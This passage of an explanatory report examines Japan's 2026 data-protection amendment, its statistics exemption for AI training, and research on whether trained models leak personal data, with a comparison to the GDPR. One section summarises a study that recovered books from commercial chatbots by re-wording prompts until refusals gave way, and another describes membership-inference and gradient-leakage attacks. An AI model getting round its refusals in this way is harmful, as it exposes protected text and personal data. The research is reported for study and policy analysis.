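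Naomi Sakurai, the federation's vice-chair, signed an opinion paper in May with five other members of the working group, including Ochiai. They described a shift from consent at the start to rules on how organisations use the data, provided that people's rights are properly protected. They also complained that the government had still not finished its work on a health data law. One representative's signature does not show that cancer patients in general accept the change, and the paper was about a health data law with its own safeguards, not the statistics exemption.

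Drug developers want long-term records of the same patients. In its regulatory reform plan of July 2026, the government mentions demand for data to support trials of drugs for rare cancers and to assess obesity drugs over many years. Permission to share data does not meet this need if hospitals keep the data in incompatible systems. Japan's new service for sharing electronic records generally stores them for no more than five years, and about 45% of clinics do not have electronic records.

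### Plans for a health data law

In June 2025 the cabinet told officials to consider a special law to protect patients while making medical data easier to use. Cabinet Office papers from June 2026 quote the instructions, which include reviewing the Next-Generation act and looking at ways to involve patients that do not depend on consent. If legislation is needed, the government aims to submit a bill to the 2027 regular Diet session.

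In its interim report of 23 January 2026, the panel proposed further work on replacing "entry regulation", which requires consent when an organisation collects data, with "exit regulation", which requires a review of whether each use is appropriate. The panel also planned to examine a common patient identifier so that researchers could link records from different sources. It is using the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for health data, as a reference.

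Several of its proposals would remove weaknesses in the special law:

- Data on income and work could be included, because both affect health.
- Researchers could use unprocessed scans and genetic data in a certified operator's secure system, unless the patient or family objected.
- Records of people who died before receiving notice could be used if their families did not object.

The second and third proposals would make the special law much more useful for the pancreatic project by letting the company train on complete scans, including those of patients who had died, without taking the files away.

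Some advocates want to go further. *医療等データの包括的利活用に向けた制度設計について* (2026) proposes a comprehensive health data law, with a single body controlling access to the data and compulsory use of secure systems. The panel's chair, Akira Morita, also heads the think tank behind the proposals, so they have influential support, though the panel may not adopt them.

Another part of the reform, a law passed in December 2025, lets public medical databases supply pseudonymised data and link it with data from certified operators. Under the July 2026 regulatory plan, the health ministry is also considering a law to collect standardised electronic records from all medical institutions, perhaps starting with hospitals of certain sizes.

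At the end of August 2026 the panel was still working through these questions. It wants to relax the consent requirement and have each use reviewed instead, whereas the exemption relaxes consent without requiring any outside review. If the Diet passes a health data law in 2027, it will have to decide whether hospitals can still share identifiable records under the exemption or whether all such sharing must go through the new review.

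## Whether a trained model can still reveal individuals

The statistics exemption covers AI training only if the finished model contains no information about individuals. Witnesses at expert hearings in both houses of the Diet doubted that training reliably produces such a model. According to Watanabe, those who favoured stronger protection argued that training a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many uses) "is not a process of anonymisation". If the training data is personal, they said, someone may be able to recover parts of it from the model or work out whose records it contained. *Akahata* reported that witnesses at the upper house hearing on 19 June expressed opposition to the exemption and concern about it.

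The government replied that the risk of re-identification was extremely low, given how far companies must generalise their results. It also promised rules requiring developers to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. Unlawfully restoring it would count as improper acquisition under the existing act.

This reply addresses the legal requirement, but the witnesses were talking about the effects of training. Requiring that a model contain nothing about individuals doesn't remove that information from the model. A model that still contains it just doesn't qualify, so a developer or the Commission needs a way to tell whether it does.

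### Two concessions

According to Watanabe's commentary on the promulgated act, the government conceded that no general technique can prove in every case that a model has completely lost the personal information it learned. The government still rejected advance review and independent audits. It plans to rely on guidelines, suitable agreements between companies, and investigations after the event.

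The second was that a developer who had processed the data as required and taken reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach if some link to individuals remained. The link might come from a rare combination of characteristics, free text, or a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data.

The second concession is sensible, since few developers could safely use the exemption without it. But it shifts the test from the result to the developer's conduct, whereas Article 2(13) excludes results about individuals however careful the company was. A patient's details might therefore survive in a model without anyone having broken the law. A Commission paper of 1 October 2026 combines the two approaches. A qualifying model must have no correspondence to specific individuals, and its developer must have measures in place against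 restoring the source data.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Researchers measure three different things when they study what a model reveals about its training data.

A language model has **memorised** a passage if its parameters allow it to reproduce that passage, rather than just something similar that anyone could guess from ordinary language. A common test gives the model the passage's first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measures how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50.

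**Extraction** means getting memorised data out of the model. Whether it succeeds depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and any filters, so a model may have memorised a telephone number that no user ever obtains.

**Membership inference** reveals less because the tester already has a record and only wants to know whether the developer trained on it. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text from outside it. Researchers often score a test by the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

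The harm from a successful membership test depends on the dataset. Someone who confirms that a web-trained model was trained on a post about a neighbour's chemotherapy learns little, because they needed the post to run the test. But if a developer trained a model only on patients of a psychiatric clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the data reveals that the person was a patient there.

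Researchers had already documented the problem that witnesses described to the Diet. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples they suspected of copying training data. About 600 did, including 32 with contact details such as addresses and phone numbers.

### Experiments on recent models

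Researchers often test extraction on books because they can easily check the output against the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied the 50-token test to models whose parameters anyone can download. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

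Commercial chatbots have extra safeguards, but these do not always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four systems the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. If a system refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request. They then measured how much of the first Harry Potter book came back nearly word for word:

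| System | Share recovered | Needed altered requests to get past refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

The table shows that parameters can hold more than general patterns, contrary to what most participants in the Commission's 2024 hearings had accepted. It does not rank the systems fairly, because the researchers used different settings for each one.

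Results on membership inference are more reassuring. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used one of the most powerful known tests. They trained many comparison models, some with a given record and some without, and checked which group the target model resembled. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the comparison models were trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

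In realistic conditions the test scored below 0.7. It beat guessing on average, but many of its results for individual records were no better than chance, because retraining the same model with different random choices could reverse them. An outsider would usually find the test even harder to carry out, because it requires training many models on similar data.

These results partly support the government. For an ordinary record in a huge dataset, an outsider would have trouble showing even that the developer used it. But an attack that works poorly on average may work better against the few people whose records stand out, and a company that reports only the average could miss them. The researchers also found no simple relationship between membership inference and other measures of privacy, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others.

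### Repetition, rarity and size

Repetition probably explains much of the gap between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*. Passages from a famous book appear on many websites, and each copy gives the model another chance to learn the exact words. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), found that models generated a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it occurred ten times in the training data rather than once. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by deleting duplicates, which is one of the easiest precautions.

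The post about the neighbour's chemotherapy probably appears only once in the training data, so a model is unlikely to reproduce it exactly. The risk would be much higher if a local news site reported her illness and dozens of others copied the story. Training on the same data several times also raises the risk, and developers often do this when they fine-tune a model on a small specialised dataset, such as one hospital's notes.

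A larger model has more room to store details. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes each, the text would total about 60,000 gigabytes, so the model could keep at most a tiny fraction of it word for word.

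That argument does little to show that any particular person is safe, though it is a good one against the fear that a language model is a compressed copy of the internet. 3.6 gigabytes is enough for 18 million short records of 200 bytes each, more than most hospital networks hold. The proportions are also very different if a developer trains the same large model on the records of a few thousand patients.

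A model is less likely to memorise a rare passage word for word than a common one, but an unusual record is easier to recognise and harder to learn as part of a general pattern. A model can learn how ordinary pneumonia progresses from thousands of patients, but if only one patient in the data has a certain rare disease, whatever the model learns about that disease comes from that patient.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) developed tests for whether models trained on electronic health records reveal information about individual patients. They distinguish ordinary medical predictions from facts a model could have learned only from one patient's record. They also consider how much an attacker must already know. If extracting one diagnosis requires a dozen of the patient's dated test results, the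 practical risk is small, because anyone with those results probably already has the patient's file.

### Removing names and filtering output

The simplest remedy discussed in the Diet was to delete or disguise names before training, as the Commission asked OpenAI to do in 2023. This prevents the most obvious disclosure, a name next to a diagnosis, but the model can still memorise the rest of a patient's record, which may be enough to identify them.

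Removing one person's details from the training data can also cause a model to memorise other people's details that it had not memorised before. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in experiments, and also found that adding some people's details made a model memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's. A developer that deletes data on request should therefore test the retrained model again for other people's details, as well as checking that the deleted details are gone.

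Output filters check the model's answers and block anything that looks like an address or a medical history. They are cheap, and a developer can improve them without retraining the model. But they leave the information in the model, and the book experiment shows that persistent users can sometimes get round safeguards. Filters also offer little protection once a developer publishes the parameters, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

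Neither measure deals well with inference, which the upper house added to its resolution. A model may work out a sensitive fact about someone who was never in its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev asked language models to guess Reddit users' location, income, sex and other characteristics from their posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Models make these guesses using general patterns, which the exemption allows them to learn. The exemption's test of the result cannot prevent this, so protection has to come from rules on how people use the finished system.

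### Keeping the data where it is

Members of the Diet also named two techniques that limit who sees the records during training. One is federated learning, which trains the model where the data is stored. Three hospitals could each train a copy of the pancreatic cancer model on their own scans and send only the changes in its parameters to the developer, which would combine them into one model.

Sharing model updates instead of scans removes the need to hand over a large file of named records, which was the Diet's main worry. But Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees a model's updates can sometimes reconstruct the images used to produce them. The finished model can also memorise a scan, just as it could if the developer had held all the data. The hospitals also need compatible systems and enough computing power, which many of them lack.

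Encrypted computation, which the Diet's debate called secret computation, lets a company analyse data without being able to read it. The hospitals encrypt their records, the computer works on the encrypted values, and only the result becomes readable. This can be practical for a sum or an average, but it is much harder for large models. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a system that splits the computation between three parties, needed about five minutes to produce a single token with a 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary computer set up for such models takes a fraction of a second, and training requires far more computation than producing one token.

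Both techniques protect the data before and during training, but they don't make the trained model less personal. A developer that relies on them still has to check the model against Article 2(13).

### Synthetic data and unlearning

A developer can also replace real records with synthetic data, which are invented records with similar statistical properties. The three retailers could generate 100,000 imaginary customers with the same purchasing patterns as the real ones, and give only these to the AI company.

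The privacy of synthetic data depends on how it is generated, because the generator must be trained on real customers' data. If the generator memorises a customer's purchases, it can reproduce them under an invented customer number. A generator that avoids this by smoothing out unusual customers may also lose the patterns that made the data useful. In medicine, these could include the rare tumours that a diagnostic model most needs to learn.

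Unlearning means trying to remove information from a model after training. The only sure way is to delete the record from the training data and retrain the model, which is too expensive to do for every request. Most methods instead adjust the existing parameters so the model stops giving the unwanted answer.

A model may still contain information it was trained to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues tested models that were supposed to have forgotten certain material while keeping their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. This evidence fits the government's first concession: a model that no longer repeats a fact in testing has not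 necessarily lost it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only technique on the Diet's list that puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. The idea is that the result should be almost as likely whether or not a given record was in the data. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ) differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results *S*:

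Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, one record can make a given result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. After studying the model, that person could justifiably raise the estimate to at most about 7%. Someone who began at 50% could reach 88%. So ε = 2 limits what the model can reveal about whether a record was used, but does not hide it completely. This limit describes the worst case, and actual tests usually reveal much less.

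This protection can have little effect on the accuracy of simple statistics. If the three retailers want to publish how many of their 100,000 customers bought baby food, they can achieve ε = 2 by adding random noise that changes the count by half a customer on average. The error grows as they publish more. If every customer could affect 1,000 such counts and the retailers divided the same ε equally among the counts, the average error would be 500 customers per count. That hardly matters for a product with 20,000 buyers, but it would make a count of 300 useless.

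To train a model this way, a developer limits how much each example can change the parameters in one step and adds noise to the combined change. The noise hides any single example's contribution, but it also hides some of the pattern the developer wants the model to learn. To compensate, the developer has to combine many more examples in each step, which takes more computing power.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows what this costs in a language model. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch at ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in 9 billion. When researchers gave it 50 tokens from its training data, they detected no memorised continuations. But it was much less capable than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size:

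| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 26% | 38% |
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% |

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so 26% is barely better than guessing. The two models also differ in their training data and methods, so privacy protection does not explain the whole gap. Still, Google itself compared VaultGemma's usefulness with ordinary models from about five years earlier. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept such a loss for a general chatbot unless the law or its customers require the privacy protection.

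The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If five sequences mention the neighbour's cancer, the limit for all five together is ε = 10, which is hardly a limit because it allows a result to become about 22,000 times as likely. A hospital can avoid this by treating everything about a patient as one record, but a developer crawling the web usually can't tell which posts are about the same person.

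The government told the Diet that Japan's technical standard in these technologies is high, and that the Commission would study how well they work and how companies could introduce them. Watanabe expects companies to combine several of them at different stages: removing details before sharing, using differential privacy or federated learning during training, filtering the output, and testing the finished model. Combining them makes sense because each technique leaves risks that another can partly reduce. Even together, they don't prove that a model can't reveal individuals, and a small developer may not be able to afford all of them.

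### Which models fit the law's assumption

The assumption that a trained model is general information suits some kinds of AI much better than others.

| Kind of model | How well it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for product groups, trained on 100,000 customers | Well | It can be small, it predicts totals, and one customer hardly affects it |
| Model that marks suspicious scans, trained on 2,000 patients | Fairly well, if tested | It gives a score and not an image, but patients with unusual tumours may stand out |
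| General language model trained on the web | Well for most private people, badly for some | It cannot store most of what it reads, but it memorises repeated text and knows facts about named people |
| Language model trained several times on one hospital's notes | Badly | The dataset is small, the text is intimate, and the model can produce whole sentences |
| Model that works by comparing new cases with stored records | Not at all | The records are part of the model |

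The last row includes some of the oldest methods in machine learning. A "nearest neighbour" program predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in the records it stores, so selling the program means selling those records, even if the program is called AI.

General language models are the most awkward case, because they are the models that lawyers most confidently place within the exemption. If a single memorised telephone number disqualified a model, probably no large language model trained in the ordinary way would qualify. If reasonable care is enough, most could qualify, but it would no longer be literally true that a qualifying model contains nothing about individuals. The government's second concession suggests that reasonable care is enough. European regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and do not presume that it is.

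The case for stricter treatment is much stronger for a model trained on medical notes. The developer knows the data is sensitive, the dataset is small enough to check, and the hospital can insist on tests before the developer releases the model. Testing before release matters most for models that anyone can download, because the Commission can later investigate and order the developer to withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.

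## Rule-making since July 2026

The government promulgated the amendment as Act No. 56 of 2026 on 17 July, a week after the Diet passed it. The act leaves the Commission to decide which kinds of AI development qualify for the statistics exemption, what public notices must contain, and what standards foreign recipients must meet. In October the Commission's secretariat set out detailed proposals on the exemption. They are drafts, and the exemption is not yet in force.

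### The timetable

The deadlines in the act run from the date of promulgation. Watanabe sets them out in the commentary he published that day:

| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Officials can start preparing the detailed rules | In force |
| 17 January 2027 | Some penalty provisions start, including the penalty for buyers who lie to list brokers | Fixed by the act |
| No later than 16 July 2028 | The statistics exemption, administrative fines, and the rules on contractors and facial data start | The cabinet still has to choose the day |
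| Every three years after that | The government reviews the law | Fixed by the act |

If the cabinet waits until the last possible day, the first review will be due in July 2031. If Watanabe's earlier guess of 1 April 2028 is right, everything will happen about three months sooner.

Administrative fines will not apply to anything a company does before the fines take effect. If a company unlawfully sells customer records in 2027 and the Commission finds out in 2029, the company may face an order or prosecution, but not an administrative fine.

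### What a company can do in the meantime

Until the exemption starts, the older consent rules apply in full. The table covers the main cases.

| Plan | Allowed now without consent? |
|---|---|
| Train a model on the company's own customer records | Yes, if this fits the purpose it announced, or if it pseudonymises the records first |
| Send records to a contractor that trains a model for the sender | Yes, by entrustment |
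| Pool identifiable records from several companies so that an AI developer can build its own product | No |
| Crawl posts in which people describe their own illnesses | Yes |
| Crawl posts in which private individuals describe other people's illnesses | No, except for academic research and a few other purposes |
| Give a developer identifiable hospital records for a commercial model | No, unless another route applies, such as joint research with a university |
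| Draft notices and negotiate contracts for a later project | Yes |

It looks unsafe for a developer to crawl the web in 2027 and rely on the exemption once it starts, because Watanabe's list of transitional provisions contains nothing that would legalise earlier collection. A developer that copied the post about the neighbour's chemotherapy before the start date would do better to delete it and crawl the page again after that date, if the page was still public.

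Yoshida (2026), in *改正個人情報保護法 情シスの対応*, advises companies' IT departments to list the contracts and internal rules they will have to change, but to wait for the detailed rules before writing the final wording. This seems right for most companies. A retailer that drafted its public notice now would probably have to rewrite it, but it will benefit from finding out which contractors hold its customer data whatever the Commission decides.

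### Who settles which details

On 31 July the Commission considered a plan for its work after enactment. According to Yoshida, the plan includes a roadmap for bringing the amendment into force. On 26 August the Commission considered an overview of everything the act leaves to cabinet orders, Commission rules and guidelines. Both papers are labelled "draft".

In its paper of 1 October, the secretariat explains how this division applies to the exemption. The cabinet has only the start date to settle. The Commission will specify in binding rules which activities are low risk, what companies must publish and how, and what protection a recipient abroad must have. Guidelines and the Commission's questions and answers will give examples and explain when a recipient "needs" the data it asks for.

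That last choice is important for medical records because the government relied on this condition to answer objections about patients' names. The condition's meaning will now depend mainly on guidelines rather than binding rules.

The secretariat is drafting its positions in instalments, and the October paper is the second. It leaves out the rules on children's data and facial data, so the first instalment presumably dealt with those. The Commission will discuss improper use, enforcement and the guidelines at later meetings, so companies still don't know what counts as reasonable care to avoid a fine.

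### The secretariat's October proposals

The 53-page paper gives no date for the rules to take effect. The secretariat puts each proposal to the Commission as a question and sometimes asks what else to include (Rijo, 2026, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*). The table separates what the Diet has decided from what the secretariat has only proposed.

| Subject | Decided, in the act | Proposed in October |
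|---|---|---|
| Qualifying activities | The result must not be about individuals, and the activity must be low risk under the Commission's rules | Creating statistics or AI models that have no correspondence to specific individuals, with four safeguards in place |
| Public notices | Companies must publish their names, the planned processing and anything else the rules require | One web page for each sharing arrangement, which names both parties and which search engines can read |
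| Agreements | The parties must state in writing that the transfer falls under Article 30-2(5) | It is "desirable" to check and record the planned result, the data fields needed and the recipient's safeguards |
| Unnecessary data | The recipient must need the data for statistical processing | The provider may not send high-risk data that the recipient does not need, unless deleting it is technically difficult |
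| Re-identification | The result must not be about individuals | The organisation must have measures to prevent anyone from restoring the original data |

**Qualifying activities.** The four safeguards are:

1. preventing use for other purposes
2. preventing unlawful sharing
3. keeping the data secure and preventing anyone from restoring the original data
4. deleting data that the organisation no longer needs

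The secretariat's description of statistical processing includes these safeguards. If the Commission adopts this approach, a developer without proper safeguards will not qualify, however general its finished model is. A retailer that gave records to such a developer might then have shared them without a valid exception.

Making security a condition of using the exemption could partly address the complaint that the Commission cannot fine a company for poor security. A developer that never had any security may have misused the exemption, and the Commission can fine a company for that. It would still have to show that the developer received something of value for the violation, which is often difficult after a leak.

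The fourth safeguard would also be stricter than Article 22, which only requires companies to try to delete data they no longer need. Under the proposal, a developer planning to keep customer records indefinitely "for future research" would have trouble showing that it qualified.

None of the four safeguards concerns what people will use the finished model for. A bank could meet all of them and later use the model to refuse loans. In his July commentary, Watanabe gives discrimination, selecting people and soliciting customers as examples of purposes that fail the low-risk test. If the Commission agrees, it will need to exclude such purposes expressly and explain whether the exclusion covers a model that selects patients for a cancer scan.

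**Public notices.** The secretariat wants notices to be transparent and easy to search for. Under the proposal, a customer who typed a retailer's name and "AI training" into a search engine should be able to find out which developer received her data. A notice inside an image, behind a login page or blocked from search engines would presumably not be enough.

With this format, a consumer group could also collect the pages automatically and build a register of who is sharing data with whom. The Commission could do the same, which would make it much easier to monitor notices, as the upper house asked it to do in July.

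A searchable page reduces companies' secrecy because competitors can find both names much more easily. The act already requires the names, although some commenters opposed this in 2025.

The proposal does less for people like the neighbour with cancer, because she could not tell from a web-crawling developer's notice whether the developer had copied the post about her.

**Agreements and data fields.** A provider would not break the act merely by skipping the "desirable" checks, but a record of them would help it show reasonable care if the recipient misused the data. For the three retailers, a few pages would be enough to describe the demand forecast, list fields such as products and purchase dates, and summarize who at the developer can open the files.

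The government told the Diet that sending clearly unnecessary names was illegal if they were easy to delete. The secretariat would let a provider leave high-risk data in only if deleting it is technically difficult. Masking names in 300,000 pages of doctors' notes is tedious, but it may not be technically difficult with suitable software, so the new wording could lead hospitals to remove more of this data.

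The new wording is narrower in another respect, because it covers only data with a high risk of harm. A name beside a diagnosis almost certainly counts, but whether a name beside a grocery list does is less clear. Retailers would be wise to delete it anyway.

The duty to prevent restoration seems to cover two risks. Someone at the developer might identify the customer behind a coded record, or a user might extract training data from the finished model. Access controls and a ban on matching records help with the first. Reducing the second requires removing duplicates from the training data and testing what the model repeats.

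The value of this duty will depend on how specific the Commission makes it. If the Commission names particular tests for high-risk models in its rules or guidelines, a hospital can ask a developer for the results. If it refers only to "appropriate measures", a developer could claim to comply by adding a sentence to its internal policy.

**Individuals' rights.** The act's text left somewhat open whether individuals' rights continue under the exemption, but the secretariat evidently thinks they do. Its diagrams of the collection and sharing rules in the October paper both show people using Article 35 to demand that an organisation stop using or sharing their data, and organisations handling complaints under Article 40.

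**Leaks and unlawful sharing.** Companies must already report serious data leaks to the Commission. The secretariat describes plans to make them report unlawful sharing as well. A developer that passed on records it had received under the exemption would then have to report its own violation. A developer that did so deliberately is unlikely to report it, but one that discovered an employee's mistake would have a clear duty to do so.

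Other changes would reduce paperwork. Rijo writes that 84% of reports concern leaks affecting one person, such as a letter sent to the wrong address. Companies could submit final reports on such cases in batches if an approved body had checked their procedures. That might leave the Commission's small staff more time for serious cases.

### Large leaks and the security guidelines

On 7 October, within a week of the October paper, the Commission published an alert in response to large data leaks. In *個人情報保護委員会、大規模な情報漏えいを受け注意喚起 MFA・EDR・ログ監視など安全管理措置の見直し案を先行提示*, 三村 (Mimura, 2026) reports that the Commission used the alert to preview new security guidelines planned for April 2027. The alert's examples include software that watches computers for signs of intrusion, regular checks of access logs, and cutting off a system once attackers get in.

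The Commission settled the draft guidelines on 28 October and invited comments from 29 October to 27 November. According to the news site 日本時事新聞, the draft adds multi-factor authentication and limits on powerful administrator accounts. Under the draft, companies should also generally not reuse IDs and passwords. In the first half of October, the Commission received 830 reports of leaks caused by unauthorised access.

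This consultation did not cover the statistics exemption, but organisations that hold data under the exemption have the same security duties as other companies. The Commission will therefore probably judge an AI developer's systems partly by these examples of suitable methods, though a company can choose others that work equally well. If the Commission keeps to its schedule, companies will have about a year to adopt the methods before the exemption starts.

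Opponents of the amendment also began citing the leaks. On 13 November, Communist Party members of the Diet asked the government and the Commission to put protection ahead of data use, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *共産党、「AI攻撃」で個人情報の保護優先を要求 マイナンバー制度の見直しなど5項目* (2026). They pointed to the view that attackers' use of AI had contributed to a surge in leaks, and asked for tighter rules for businesses, support for smaller firms, help for victims, and a review of the national identity number system that would consider abolishing it.

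Nobody can use the exemption yet, so it cannot have caused the autumn's leaks, but the leaks are still relevant to it. When three retailers send their records to a developer, criminals have one more place to attack, and it holds all three sets. Deleting the records soon after training reduces this risk, which makes the proposed deletion safeguard more important than it may look.

The Commission is also reconsidering how public bodies handle personal information. On 28 October it announced a 12-member study group chaired by Joji Shishido, a law professor at Tokyo University. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group will examine the practice of each department keeping its own records, with a view to wider use of data and AI, and will publish interim findings in autumn 2027. The amendment already widens public bodies' old exception for compiling statistics to cover the same AI development as the companies'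 exemption. The group's work could therefore affect how readily a city shares data such as health records with a developer.

### A plan to make large data holders notify the state

On 5 October the Thai news agency InfoQuest relayed a Kyodo News report that the government plans to tighten some controls on personal data while relaxing others. It would amend Japan's economic security law to require organisations that hold large amounts of sensitive personal data to notify the state before passing it to a third party. The government aims to submit a bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027.

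The existing law, which dates from 2022, supports important technologies and supply chains, and lets the state check equipment before operators of critical infrastructure install it. The new concern is that people abroad could use AI to search large datasets for information they could use to watch or blackmail someone, including people involved in important decisions. A dataset of a million medical records is more dangerous now because nobody has to read it by hand to find that information.

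According to Kyodo's sources, the plan has these main features:

- It would cover medical histories, location data, genetic data, financial transactions, and biometric data such as fingerprints and facial recognition data.
- The duty would depend on how much data an organisation holds. The government expects it to apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals.
- Organisations would also have to notify the state before storing the data with an outside cloud service or data centre.
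- The government is considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer, mainly on national security grounds.

The measures are still at the planning stage. An expert panel was due to start discussing them in late October, including the supervision of cloud companies and penalties for organisations that avoid notification.

The plan could limit the exemption in practice, although it would not change the APPI's consent rules. Under the exemption, a hospital can share scans with a developer without an official's approval. If the plan became law, a hospital group with two million patients might have to notify the state before sending scans of only 2,000 of them, because the duty depends on how much data the group holds. If the government also adopted the screening system, officials could stop a transfer that met every condition of the exemption.

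If the developer collected records from many hospitals, it could become a large holder itself and might then have to submit its own notification to the state for training on a rented cloud service. That would add to the advantage of companies with their own data centres.

The plan would affect other uses of the exemption less. The reported list does not cover the three retailers' purchase histories unless officials interpret "financial transactions" broadly. A developer that crawls public posts for its own model does not receive them from a large data holder, so the plan would have little effect on the collection rule.

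The proposal would partly address the worry of some Diet members about companies working for foreign intelligence services, because a check before the transfer could stop the data from leaving, while a penalty would come only afterwards. But national security officials would check who controls the recipient, and a Japanese marketing company receiving named psychiatric records might pass easily.

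## How European law treats the same uses

European law doesn't generally require consent for AI training either. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, gives companies six legal grounds for handling personal data, and consent is one of them. The GDPR differs from Japan's exemption mainly in what it requires in place of consent and in how it treats medical and other sensitive data.

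### Six legal grounds

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a ground for everything it does with personal data, including storing it:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- protecting someone's life
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of the company or of someone else

AI developers have good reasons not to rely on consent, since people can withdraw it at any time and a developer that crawls the web has no practical way to ask for it. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers often rely on legitimate interests instead, although the legality of doing so has been disputed.

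For ordinary data, this made Europe more permissive than Japan before 2026. A Japanese retailer generally needed its customers' consent to give their records to an independent AI developer, while a French retailer could argue that its interests justified the transfer. Because the Japanese amendment does not copy the European list of grounds, Nakazaki thinks it is more useful to ask which APPI rules become looser or tighter than to ask whether Japan is moving closer to Europe.

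### The test for legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a test with three steps. Suppose three European retailers want to give purchase records to a developer that will train a demand-forecasting model and sell it:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It must be lawful, real and clearly described. Selling a forecasting model should qualify, since the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can.
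2. **Does the company need the data for it?** If the model would work about as well without customers' names, the retailers may not send the names.
3. **Do the customers' interests outweigh it?** This depends on how private the data is, what customers could reasonably expect, what might happen to them, and what safeguards the companies have in place.

The companies carry out this test themselves and must be able to justify the result to a regulator. Japan's exemption doesn't require them to weigh interests. Once a project counts as statistical processing and meets the published conditions, it can go ahead even if customers would strongly dislike it. The European test protects people better in such cases but is harder to predict, because a company can't be sure that a court will weigh the interests the same way the company did.

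### Sensitive data, research and statistics

Sensitive data requires an exception as well as a legal ground. Article 9 bans the processing of data about health, beliefs, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. The exceptions most relevant to AI training are explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research or statistics under a law with suitable safeguards. Legitimate interests are not an exception. Article 10 separately requires that the processing of criminal records be under official control or authorised by law.

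The ban is difficult to obey when crawling the web, because almost any large collection of web pages contains at least one sensitive item. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that one such item is enough for the ban to apply when a company collects a mixed set of data as a block and cannot separate the items.

The GDPR's provisions on statistics are its closest match to the Japanese exemption. Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the regulation's preamble, describes statistical results as aggregate data that is not used for decisions about a particular person. Japan's definition of statistical processing also excludes results about individuals. Under Article 5, a company may normally reuse data for statistics even if it collected the data for another purpose.

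The European provisions allow developers less than the Japanese exemption does. Article 89 requires safeguards, and a company must work without identifying people if it can still reach its result that way. For sensitive data, the company also needs an EU or national law that permits the statistical use. Germany's allows research and statistics without consent if the organisation's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. It is uncertain whether training a commercial model counts as statistics, particularly if the model will later help make decisions about individuals.

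### The right to object

Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests if their reasons relate to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A similar right covers research and statistics, except where a public-interest task requires the processing. Japan's exemption does not include a right to object.

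The European right works best before training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. A customer who hears about the retailers' project a month in advance can keep her records out of it. The woman with cancer whose neighbour posted about her treatment would probably not find out until after a developer had trained on the post.

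### When a model counts as anonymous

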